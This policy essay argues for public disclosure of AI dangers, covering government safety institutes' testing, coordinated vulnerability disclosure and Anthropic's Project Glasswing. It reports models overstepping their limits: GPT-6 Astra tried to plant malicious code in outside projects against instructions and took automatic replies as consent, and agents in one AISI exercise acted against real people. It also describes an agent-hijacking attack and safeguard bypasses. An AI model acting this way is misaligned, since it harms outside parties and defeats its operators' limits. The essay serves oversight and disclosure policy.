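After the same meeting, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be right, but citizens can do little with it unless independent cryptographers can examine the evidence and tell them whether they agree.

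### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that telling the government in confidence could make secrecy worse. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds one to hide it for months while a few dozen people check whether it is trustworthy. Company leaders and a few officials from the executive branch would read the warnings and decide which to ignore.

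On this account, the company would want the President to know. If it had not told the White House and an employee spoke out, the President might shut the project down. A President who already knew would be more likely to treat the employee as a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, because each could leak. So the confidential report, which was supposed to let the government check the company, would give both the company and the White House a secret to protect.

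Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would make rivals race harder and cut corners on safety. He now thinks they are racing about as hard as they can anyway, and that China's government will probably learn what is happening even if Americans don't. He cites the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants developers to publish what their best internal models can do, along with a *safety case*, a document that explains why the company thinks it isn't endangering the public. He doesn't want them to publish model weights, which terrorists could use. He would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models, and estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking them.

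His argument is partly a prediction about how powerful people would behave, and he says he isn't confident in it. Presidents also have reasons to distrust a company that might become more powerful than they are. Ten thousand researchers would be hard to monitor, and some of what they learned would reach people who wanted to misuse it. But the argument doesn't depend on bad intentions, because officials who approve a risky project in secret become partly responsible for it, and disclosures that embarrass the company would then embarrass them too. A developer that has involved officials in its decision can't treat them as an independent check on it.

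### When a confidential report would be enough

A confidential report could discharge a developer's duty to citizens, as far as the withheld details are concerned, under conditions like these:

1. The office that receives the report has the power and the staff to reduce the danger.
2. The developer has no good reason to think that the office would rather bury the report or exploit the danger.
3. A public rule, adopted openly, states what the office may keep secret, who decides, and how officials interpret the rule.
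4. Somebody who took no part in the decision, such as a court or a committee of the legislature, can read the report and object.
5. The secrecy ends on a fixed date or once the danger has passed, and the public then learns what the danger was and what officials did about it.
6. The developer checks whether the office has acted, and warns the people at risk in some other way if it hasn't. Meanwhile, it makes no public statement that the report would contradict.

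The last condition follows from the Tarasoff case, in which the therapists still had a duty to the victim after telling the police. It also keeps the developer from treating the report to government as proof that it has met its duty to citizens.

A confidential report to government is not enough for general findings that citizens could safely hear at once. Knowing that frontier models can break into hospital systems, for example, helps voters judge candidates' policies on AI, but they can't use that information in this year's election if the government publishes it next year.

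Suppose the developer in the hospital-software case reports the flaws on the day it finds them, to an office that can postpone the release. The office postpones it by a few weeks, until hospitals have installed the repair, and then publishes an account of what happened. The patients would have little to complain about. But if the office can only send comments, and the developer releases the model on schedule, the hospitals will still be open to attack. The developer would know this when it chose to release the model, so its report wouldn't excuse its failure to tell the hospitals.

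## Can testing by a government safety institute replace public disclosure?

An office that only reads a developer's report has to trust what the developer wrote. A safety institute can test the model itself before release, so its involvement seems like a better substitute for public disclosure. Whether patients and voters still need to know the results depends on what the institute gets to see, whom it tells, and whether anybody has to act on its findings.

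### What an access agreement provides

The American arrangements date from August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get major new models before and after their release and suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

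On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then renamed CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the earlier ones, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that nobody outside could yet use. The official announcements and accounts of particular tests give a fair idea of how such an agreement works:

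1. The developer lets the institute use the model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what it is able to do without them. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, AISI could also read all of the model's written reasoning, as Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, explain.
2. The institute runs its tests. NIST gave no minimum period. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released it, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.
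3. The institute gives its findings to the developer and to other officials. Specialists from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests, some of which may happen in classified settings.
4. If the testers find a danger, the developer decides what to do about it, unless another part of the government steps in.
5. Somebody decides whether to publish. NIST wrote in May of "information-sharing" and of a clear understanding "in government", but did not mention publishing results.

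The arrangement can work well for users. In July 2025 CAISI looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on websites for its users. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the testers found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. An attacker could then have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI presents the episode as an example of quick feedback and repair, and it chose to publish this account that September.

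A less cooperative company could have ignored the testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither the companies nor anyone in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. CAISI had apparently tested Anthropic's technology a few days before the export controls of June 2026 took two of the company's models offline, but Transformer found little sign that the test results influenced the decision to impose the controls.

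### Checking, informing officials and informing the public

An institute can check a developer's claims, inform officials, and inform the public, and it can do any of these without the others. In the hospital-software case, testers might confirm the developer's claim that the model can break into the software and then brief the health ministry. The ministry could prepare, but patients and voters would know no more than before.

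In June 2026, US officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the President's new order on AI testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. They also told it to take down the May announcement. CAISI kept testing models and coordinating with other agencies, so the companies and the government still had everything the agreements had offered them.

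Some of what developers claim is too vague for an institute to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. The scores depend partly on judgement and measure written commitments, not what companies do. But many of the frameworks commit the company only to act "as appropriate" or say that it "may consider" a pause. An institute that can measure whether a model is able to attack a network still can't test whether a company has kept such a commitment.

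### What Britain's institute has published

AISI cannot regulate developers, but it publishes results about named models. Four sets from 2026 illustrate what readers can learn.

| Published | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| May | A newer version of Mythos Preview | The same network | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |
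| May | The same newer version | "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial network | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated hacking exercises with real-looking targets out of bounds | Tried to plant malicious code in an outside project in 29% of runs |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | "Zero Energy", a simulated network with stronger defences | Completed in all 11 runs that finished |
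| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | The same network | Completed in all 12 runs |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gave outsiders a way to judge Anthropic's claim that the model was too powerful for general release. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a network attack exercise that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

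Some sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. The research group Epoch AI collected all the public evidence it could find for its investigation, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. An inquiry like that needs results from someone other than Anthropic. A company may want to overstate its model's power as well as hide its faults, and if officials keep their test results private, outsiders will struggle to detect either.

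The April results were soon out of date. Anthropic gave AISI a newer version, and within about a month AISI reported the higher success rates in the table. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes these rates. If AISI had tested only once, before release, readers would have seen only the lower figures.

OpenAI's system card reported 60 attacks by Astra in 499 runs, or 12%. AISI's September report on Astra corrected the impression this figure could have given readers. Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times and found that Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. They had made the simulation more realistic since their earlier tests, which may account for some of the gap between 12% and 29%.

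The testers' findings can also help ordinary users of agents. In the ten scenarios where Astra misbehaved most, it acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After the testers added one sentence ruling out anything not listed as in scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Astra often asked for permission first, and in 44% of the original runs it treated an automatic reply as consent. Anyone who runs an agent therefore has good reason to spell out its limits and not to let a script answer its questions. The testers had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, and Astra may again have suspected that it was in a simulation, so the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

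The December results prompted advice to every organisation in Britain. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, without deliberately leaving a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the models had no safeguards, faced no human defenders, and had more access to internal systems than AISI intended because of a mistake in the set-up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thought the result serious enough to tell organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also advised them to deal with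 flaws in internet-connected systems within hours and to take old systems offline if they can't maintain them. A hospital could follow this advice without learning how the models broke in.

TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that the prime minister had the Zero Energy findings before a speech on 30 November, the day before AISI published them. Giving officials findings a few days early is easy to defend if they use the time to prepare advice. But AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI had been selling the model for about two weeks by the time customers could read the results.

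In August AISI also disclosed a failure of its own. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. AISI's candour is a reason to trust it. The incident also shows that testers can impose risks on outsiders, who then have a claim on the institute as well as on the developer.

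Other publications are more useful to voters than to users. AISI released its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report would become a regular publication. AISI's testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, although a general method that once took minutes to find now took several hours. A voter can use these findings to judge a minister's claim that safeguards have solved the problem.

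AISI says on its blog that it shares "many" of its tools and findings. It chooses which ones, so nobody outside can tell how much it leaves out.

### How the American centre went quiet

The US centre used to publish too, releasing joint evaluations with AISI of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. The administration finished its testing framework by early August 2026, but the centre, now called CAISI, had still not resumed publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In August, Congress had started asking why it wasn't publishing.

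One result did appear after the June order to stop. In July AISI's blog listed a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It found that the model's hacking skills trailed those of the leading American closed models, which American officials had little reason to hide. One example doesn't prove that these officials select results to suit themselves, but readers can't rule it out if the officials decide what to publish.

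The Associated Press describes a centre poorly placed to resist pressure. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. CAISI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's request for informal reports. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's higher figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes part of a loan. Transformer says the centre nonetheless has some of the best technical staff in Washington.

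The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the results and publishes them. Buyers can read them before choosing a car.

NIST had trouble publishing its test findings even before the present administration took office. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a NIST exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the report, reportedly to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that releasing similar studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden.

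### Would developers withdraw their models?

Defenders of private testing can argue that publicity would destroy the arrangement:

1. Developers give institutes access voluntarily.
2. Published findings can embarrass a developer or help its rivals.
3. A developer that expects this will give less access, or none.
4. An institute without access can't find dangers or get them repaired.
5. So an institute protects people better by keeping its findings private.

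Developers' dealings with AISI count against the third premise. AISI published its Mythos results in April, and Anthropic gave it a newer version within weeks. AISI published unflattering findings about Astra on 28 September, and in November OpenAI let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Microsoft started a new collaboration with AISI in May 2026, when the institute's habit of publishing was already well known. In the United States, OpenAI urged the government to strengthen CAISI just as officials were silencing the agency.

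This record may be incomplete, since AISI could have withheld its worst findings to keep its access. Companies may also welcome some of the publicity, because a report that a model solved the hardest test yet helps advertise it. So developers will evidently accept a lot of publication, but perhaps not all of it. An institute can make publication easier for them to accept by leaving out attack methods and trade secrets, and by waiting until the developer has fixed a flaw before reporting it. If developers still threatened to withdraw, that would be a better reason for legislators to make access compulsory than to let the companies decide what the public may learn about them.

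### What "tested" tells the public

An unpublished test can also make people feel safer than they should. CBS News reported that after OpenAI submitted Astra to the White House's review, Sam Altman called the process "productive". Customers who heard this might reasonably have had more confidence in the model, but without the results it is hard to say how much more was justified.

Suppose 20 of every 100 new models are dangerous. An institute tests all 100, catches 18 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 safe ones.

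| What happens to the results | What a customer knows about a model | Chance that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Secret, and developers change nothing | It was tested | 20% |
| Secret, but developers repair half of the dangerous models the institute caught | It was tested | 11% |
| Published, and developers change nothing | It passed | 3% (2 of 74) |
| Published, and developers change nothing | It was flagged | 69% (18 of 26) |

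If the government tests every model but keeps the results secret, and developers ignore them, knowing that a model was tested doesn't help a customer judge its risk. If developers repair some of the dangerous models, secret testing makes her safer, so defenders of private testing are right that it can do good. But she can't tell whether her risk is still 20% or has fallen to 11%, and she may well assume it is 3%.

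A developer that mentions a government test without its result encourages people to rely on the model without giving them the information they need to judge it. Institutes could address this by requiring in the access agreement that any company that publicly mentions a test also publish a fair summary of the findings. A company could then keep the findings private only by not mentioning the test publicly.

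### What an institute would need

An institute's testing could replace a developer's disclosure only if the institute were independent of both politicians and developers. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing, which is an awkward role for a body that may have to tell the public that a company's model is dangerous. AISI is also part of a government, and it depends on developers' goodwill for access. Transformer reported in July that a House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but unless the law also settled who decides whether to publish, officials could still order it to withhold its findings.

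The institute would also need to be able to find dangers before customers encounter them, which takes more than money and staff. AISI had expected no public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, but the first models it tried did. Its test of Astra drew on attacks that earlier models had already carried out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that spotting new kinds of failure "remains an urgent and open technical question".

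Finally, it would need power to publish its findings or to stop a release, and these powers serve different people. An institute that could stop a release until hospitals had repaired their software would protect patients even if it published nothing, but voters couldn't judge whether it was too strict or too lax. Publishing alone would inform voters but might leave the hospitals open to attack. AISI publishes in practice but can't stop a release. CAISI currently does neither, although other officials can use export controls.

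An institute with all of this could still miss what the developer knows. Testers see how a model behaves during their tests, while the developer also has records of incidents, near misses and safeguards that failed during months of internal use. In the hospital-software case, four days of testing might not uncover the flaws. The institute could account for those flaws only if the developer handed over its own findings along with the model.

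## When should those who can fix a hazard be told first?

Only the companies that make the hospitals' software can repair it. A safety institute couldn't, even if it had all of the developer's findings. The companies need time, and if the developer told everyone at once, criminals could attack before a repair was ready. Security researchers face this problem whenever they find a flaw in somebody else's program, and many use *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. They first tell those who can repair the flaw, then tell the public after an agreed delay called an *embargo*.

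### From private report to publication

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University acts as a go-between for people who find flaws and companies that have to repair them. A typical case, as CERT/CC describes it, goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker or to CERT/CC, which checks the report and passes it on.
2. The maker acknowledges the report. If it doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to alert other companies that build the software into their products, sends the maker a reminder and publishes anyway.
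3. CERT/CC sets an embargo, which it can negotiate with the finder and the maker.
4. The maker writes and tests a repair, or *patch*. If possible, companies that build on its software get the patch before the public hears of the flaw.
5. On the agreed date, CERT/CC and usually the maker or the finder publish notices that explain the flaw and how to deal with it.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets an embargo of 45 days from the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard.

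Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows longer. Its *90+30 policy* gives makers 90 days to release a patch. If they meet the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, which gives users time to install it. Makers that need slightly longer can ask for up to 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

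The two organisations disagree about who else should hear early. CERT/CC generally tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, including critical infrastructure sites it thinks are at risk, so a hospital might get a private warning. Google Project Zero (2019) normally refuses when affected organisations ask for its reports. In its experience, sharing them under embargo has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

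Since July 2025 the team has tried a compromise. It announces the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details (Willis, 2025). For example, Google Project Zero's public list shows that it reported flaws in macOS to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. In Pozen's terms, this turns a deep secret into a shallow one. Apple's customers can't learn what the flaws are, but they know when to ask whether Apple has repaired them.

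### Why the date should be fixed

If the maker decides when a flaw is published, it has little reason to fix it quickly. Repairs cost money, and customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Researchers who later worked at Project Zero had let makers set the timetable for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. Project Zero set a fixed deadline instead, and by July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before users could get a patch.

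Those figures come from Google, which has an interest in defending its policy. The team also says that some makers have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide independent evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a security website, to compare how quickly makers released patches with and without public disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a maker that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If a maker had a 1% chance of finishing on any given day without disclosure, disclosure would cut its average time to a patch from 100 days to about 40.

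However, the data are old and can be interpreted in more than one way. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, dates them to 2001–2003 and uses a plot of them to question the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A simple plot can mislead, because flaws that become public early may be harder or easier to repair than the rest. That difference could also bias the original estimate if the statistical model didn't fully account for it.

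Publishing a flaw is also different from publishing a working attack. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports on a study of 473 flaws that attackers had used. The study found that releasing attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and didn't make companies fix flaws more urgently. A deadline is a better way to apply pressure, because most makers meet it and flaws are rarely published before they are fixed.

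### The cost of waiting

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw. Suppose they have a 1% chance each day of finding it, whatever happened on earlier days. The chance that they find it within *t* days is then 1 − 0.99^t, or 1 − 0.95^t if the daily chance is 5%.

| Length of embargo | Chance that attackers have found the flaw, at 1% a day | At 5% a day |
|---|---|---|
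| 7 days | 7% | 30% |
| 30 days | 26% | 79% |
| 45 days | 36% | 90% |
| 90 days | 60% | 99% |

If AI raises the daily chance that attackers will find a flaw from 1% to 5%, they are about as likely to find it within six days as they used to be within 30. That doesn't mean finders should publish after six days, because publishing without a patch reveals the flaw to every attacker who hasn't found it yet.

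In the hospital-software case, the repair takes six weeks. With a 1% daily chance of discovery, attackers would know about the flaw for an average of about eight of those 42 days. With a 5% chance, they would know for about 24. If the developer published everything on the first day, attackers could know for all 42 days, but the hospitals could defend themselves, for instance by disconnecting some of their systems. For publication to leave patients safer, those defences would have to reduce the daily danger by more than 82% in the first case, but only by more than 42% in the second. (This assumes that attackers can use published details at once, and that hospitals do nothing without a warning.)

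Faster discovery therefore makes an embargo less valuable, but not worthless, since few hospitals could manage for six weeks without their computers. It also strengthens the case for CERT/CC's practice of privately warning some of the organisations at risk. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw each day, they will probably have found it within two weeks, so a leak from a hospital would do less damage than it did when discovery was slower.

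Users also have less time to update once a flaw is public. CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) cites figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that the average time before attackers exploited a flaw fell from 61 days to 28.5. A hospital that installs updates every three months would often be too late. The figures don't show how much of the change is due to AI.

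### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied something like an embargo to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills AISI tested that month. It gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing but withheld the model from the public, so that defenders could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic warned that it would "not be long" before such abilities spread, and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

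According to Fortune (2026), the first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software could use the model to check their own systems and open-source code.

Everyone else had to wait, including many foreign defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join, and CyberScoop reported that they were in 15 countries. Communications operators and other infrastructure sectors joined only then, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Each organisation had to meet security requirements.

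A hospital outside the programme could still benefit if its software supplier was inside, by installing the resulting patches. But if the supplier was a small firm that was also outside, neither the firm nor the hospital would have benefited from the model.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, said that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

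A fixed deadline for publishing a flaw works on a company that could repair it sooner if it chose to, but a volunteer who receives a hundred reports in a month can't necessarily work any faster. If the finder then publishes on schedule, users suffer for a delay that pressure couldn't have prevented. A developer whose model produces that many reports should help with the repairs, by sending a proposed patch with each report or paying somebody to write one.

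The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Coordinated disclosure does require keeping the details of unpatched flaws secret. But Anthropic promised much more information once patches were "widely deployed", without giving a date against which anyone could check that promise. It also published a ledger of its disclosures on 22 May, but Garrity (2026), who tracks the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had then not updated it for about three months.

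### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

When several companies search the same code with powerful models, they will often find the same flaws, and may send the code's maintainers more reports than they can handle. The US government's response is GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse that President Trump's June order called for. According to the White House (2026), GOLD EAGLE collects reports of flaws from across industries, decides which are most urgent, reduces duplicate searches and sends information about repairs to defenders inside and outside government. It was already taking reports when the administration announced it on 14 July.

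The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the clearinghouse is in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Carahsoft, a technology supplier, says in *Gold Eagle Initiative AI Cyber Clearinghouse* that participation is voluntary for private companies. The clearinghouse is focusing first on open-source maintainers, who have received more AI-generated reports than they can sort through. Carahsoft also lists healthcare networks among the sectors concerned.

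It is still unclear whether a particular hospital could join. The law firm McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* noted that the system wasn't open to the public and that its eventual users were uncertain. Protect Democracy asked for the terms of participation in its lawsuit over the White House testing framework. According to Bot Mutiny, nothing on the government's October list of withheld records is described as those terms.

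A company might also worry about who reads its report. Steptoe, another law firm, lists the director of the NSA among the officials the order puts in charge of the clearinghouse, and the NSA once used a Windows flaw for years before warning Microsoft. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused GOLD EAGLE in this way. A published deadline for reporting each flaw to the software's maker would still reassure companies more than a general promise to fix flaws quickly.

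### Reporting dangerous abilities

Before GOLD EAGLE, early advocates of a central clearinghouse for AI dangers wanted it to cover more than software flaws. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed that developers and outside researchers report dangerous abilities to a coordinator in the US government. These abilities would include helping non-experts make biological weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The coordinator would pass important reports to groups of agencies that could respond before the public heard about them.

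In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks. The government and the developer then use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing later did something similar, except that Anthropic itself largely decided the defenders' head start. For newer dangers, such as models that deceive people, O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency was clearly responsible for responding, so they wanted the President or Congress to name agencies to lead each group.

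A dangerous ability is harder to define than a software flaw, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies that fear liability might report almost everything and swamp the coordinator, or report too little if they doubt that the law protects them. The proposal also conflicts somewhat with fixed deadlines. O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders "maximal time" before publication, but Project Zero's experience suggests that organisations with unlimited time often take too long.

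*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) applies coordinated disclosure to flaws that outsiders find in AI models. It proposes a standard form for reports and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. It also calls for a shared centre to pass reports to every affected developer, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on another's. Under this system, a researcher who saw the hospital-case model ignore its instructions would have somewhere to report it, and rival developers could check their own models. The researcher could also press the developer for a repair, as outsiders do with software makers.

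### Dangers without a repair

Embargoes usually end when there is a patch, but some flaws cannot be fully repaired. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in computer processors, companies could not redesign the chips already in people's computers. They could only reduce the danger, mostly through software changes, and Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days.

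Biological dangers are harder still. O'Brien and colleagues' other example is an improved open-source tool that helps people design pathogens. The government might develop countermeasures, but that could take years, and nobody can recall every downloaded copy of the tool. An embargo that lasted until the danger was gone might never end, but publishing full instructions after 90 days would be reckless.

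In such a case, the method should stay secret for as long as it is dangerous, but the public should learn on a fixed date that the danger exists and what officials are doing about it. Even this announcement needs more care than Project Zero's. Willis argues that announcing that a product has a flaw gives attackers little help, because everyone expects complex software to have flaws. People don't expect a particular biology tool to help with weapons, so naming it could help an attacker know where to look. The announcement could describe the type of danger without naming the tool.

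### When the developer creates the danger

Project Zero mostly reports other companies' mistakes, so it loses little by publishing them. A developer that finds a danger in its own model has to set its own deadline for publishing, and may be the only one who knows about the danger.

In the hospital-software case, the software companies have to repair the flaws, but only the developer can stop its model from acting outside its instructions. If the developer had to tell only those who could fix the model's behavior, it could keep the finding to itself and still claim to have followed the rule. It should therefore report the behavior to somebody outside, such as a safety institute, and agree on a date for telling users. Google's Project Zero is a partial precedent, since it reports flaws in Google's own Chrome and Android through the same procedures that outside researchers use.

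Most people who discover a flaw can't stop criminals from discovering it too, but the developer can postpone the release of a model that would help them. If it releases the model after four weeks, knowing that the repair takes six, it can't defend its silence during the last two weeks as protection for the patients, because that silence mainly protects its release date. It could instead give the model only to the software companies until the hospitals have installed the patch, and bear the cost of the delay.

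### When the defenders can't be listed

An embargo requires somebody to decide whom to tell. That is easy for a flaw in a web browser, which usually has one maker. It is harder for a flaw in open-source code that thousands of companies have copied into their products, because nobody has a complete list of those companies.

Sometimes almost everyone is in a position to guard against a hazard. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can imitate a person's voice well enough to fool close relatives on the phone. Banks can look more carefully at unusual payments, but the best defence may be for families to agree on a question that only the real relative could answer. They can't do that until they hear about the danger. Telling the banks first would give them a little time to prepare but leave everyone else unprotected. The developer should tell the public before it releases the model, without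 publishing instructions for the fraud.

For the copied code, the developer could first tell the people who maintain the original, then the largest companies that use it. After that, it would have to rely on a public notice, preferably issued the day the patch came out. If it kept adding companies to a private list instead, the secret would probably leak, and companies not on the list might learn of the flaw only when somebody attacked them.

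## What are people in other countries owed?

Many of the organisations missing from a developer's private list will be in other countries. A hospital in Melbourne may run the same software as one in Ohio, and an AI agent can attack either over the internet. But only the Ohio hospital's patients can vote for the officials who regulate an American developer.

### Does nationality matter?

Cosmopolitans hold that every person matters equally, whatever country she lives in. In *Cosmopolitanism and Sovereignty* (1992), Thomas Pogge adds that each person has this standing for everybody, not just for her compatriots. A cosmopolitan could argue for disclosure like this:

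1. Someone who exposes a person to a serious risk owes her information about it.
2. How strong her claim is depends on the danger she faces, and her nationality makes no difference to that.
3. An AI model can endanger people abroad as seriously as people at home.
4. So people abroad can have as strong a claim to the information as people at home.

Foreigners may sometimes have a stronger complaint than the developer's fellow citizens. Hansson would allow a developer to expose someone to risk only within a fair system that works to her advantage. If the developer doesn't sell its model in her country, she bears some of the risk and gets few of the benefits. In his essay on fellow countrymen, Goodin also points out that a government may do things to its own citizens, such as conscripting them, that it may not do to foreigners.

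The second premise is the controversial one. Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that the most demanding duties of justice hold only among members of the same state. He reasons that the state forces its members to obey its laws and acts in their name, so it must justify to each of them the inequalities those laws produce. Michael Blake similarly argues in *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) that coercion restricts people's autonomy, so a state owes the people it coerces a justification that it doesn't owe to outsiders.

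On this institutional view, a patient in Melbourne can't demand that Americans explain how they weighed her safety against economic growth. But Nagel and Blake were writing mainly about inequality, and both think foreigners have some claims. Nagel accepts a "minimal humanitarian morality" that applies to everyone. It requires people to leave others free to pursue their own ends, and to relieve them of extreme threats if they can do so without serious sacrifice. Blake thinks everyone is entitled to the conditions of an autonomous life, which an attack on a hospital could easily destroy.

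Suppose a chemical factory stands just upstream of a border. On the institutional view, the villagers on the other side have no right to an equal share of the wealth it creates, or to an explanation of how the factory's government taxes it. They can still demand a warning if a tank bursts. Giving one takes the factory very little effort and may save their lives, so even Nagel's minimal morality requires it.

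Cosmopolitans and institutionalists therefore agree that a developer should warn the Melbourne hospital of a serious attack. They disagree about what the patients can demand beyond a warning, such as the developer's reasons for accepting a 1% chance of an attack to release its model sooner. The institutional view also gives a company little reason to favour its compatriots, because Nagel's and Blake's arguments depend on what a state does to its members, such as taxing or imprisoning them, and a developer can't do those things.

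### Everyone a decision might affect

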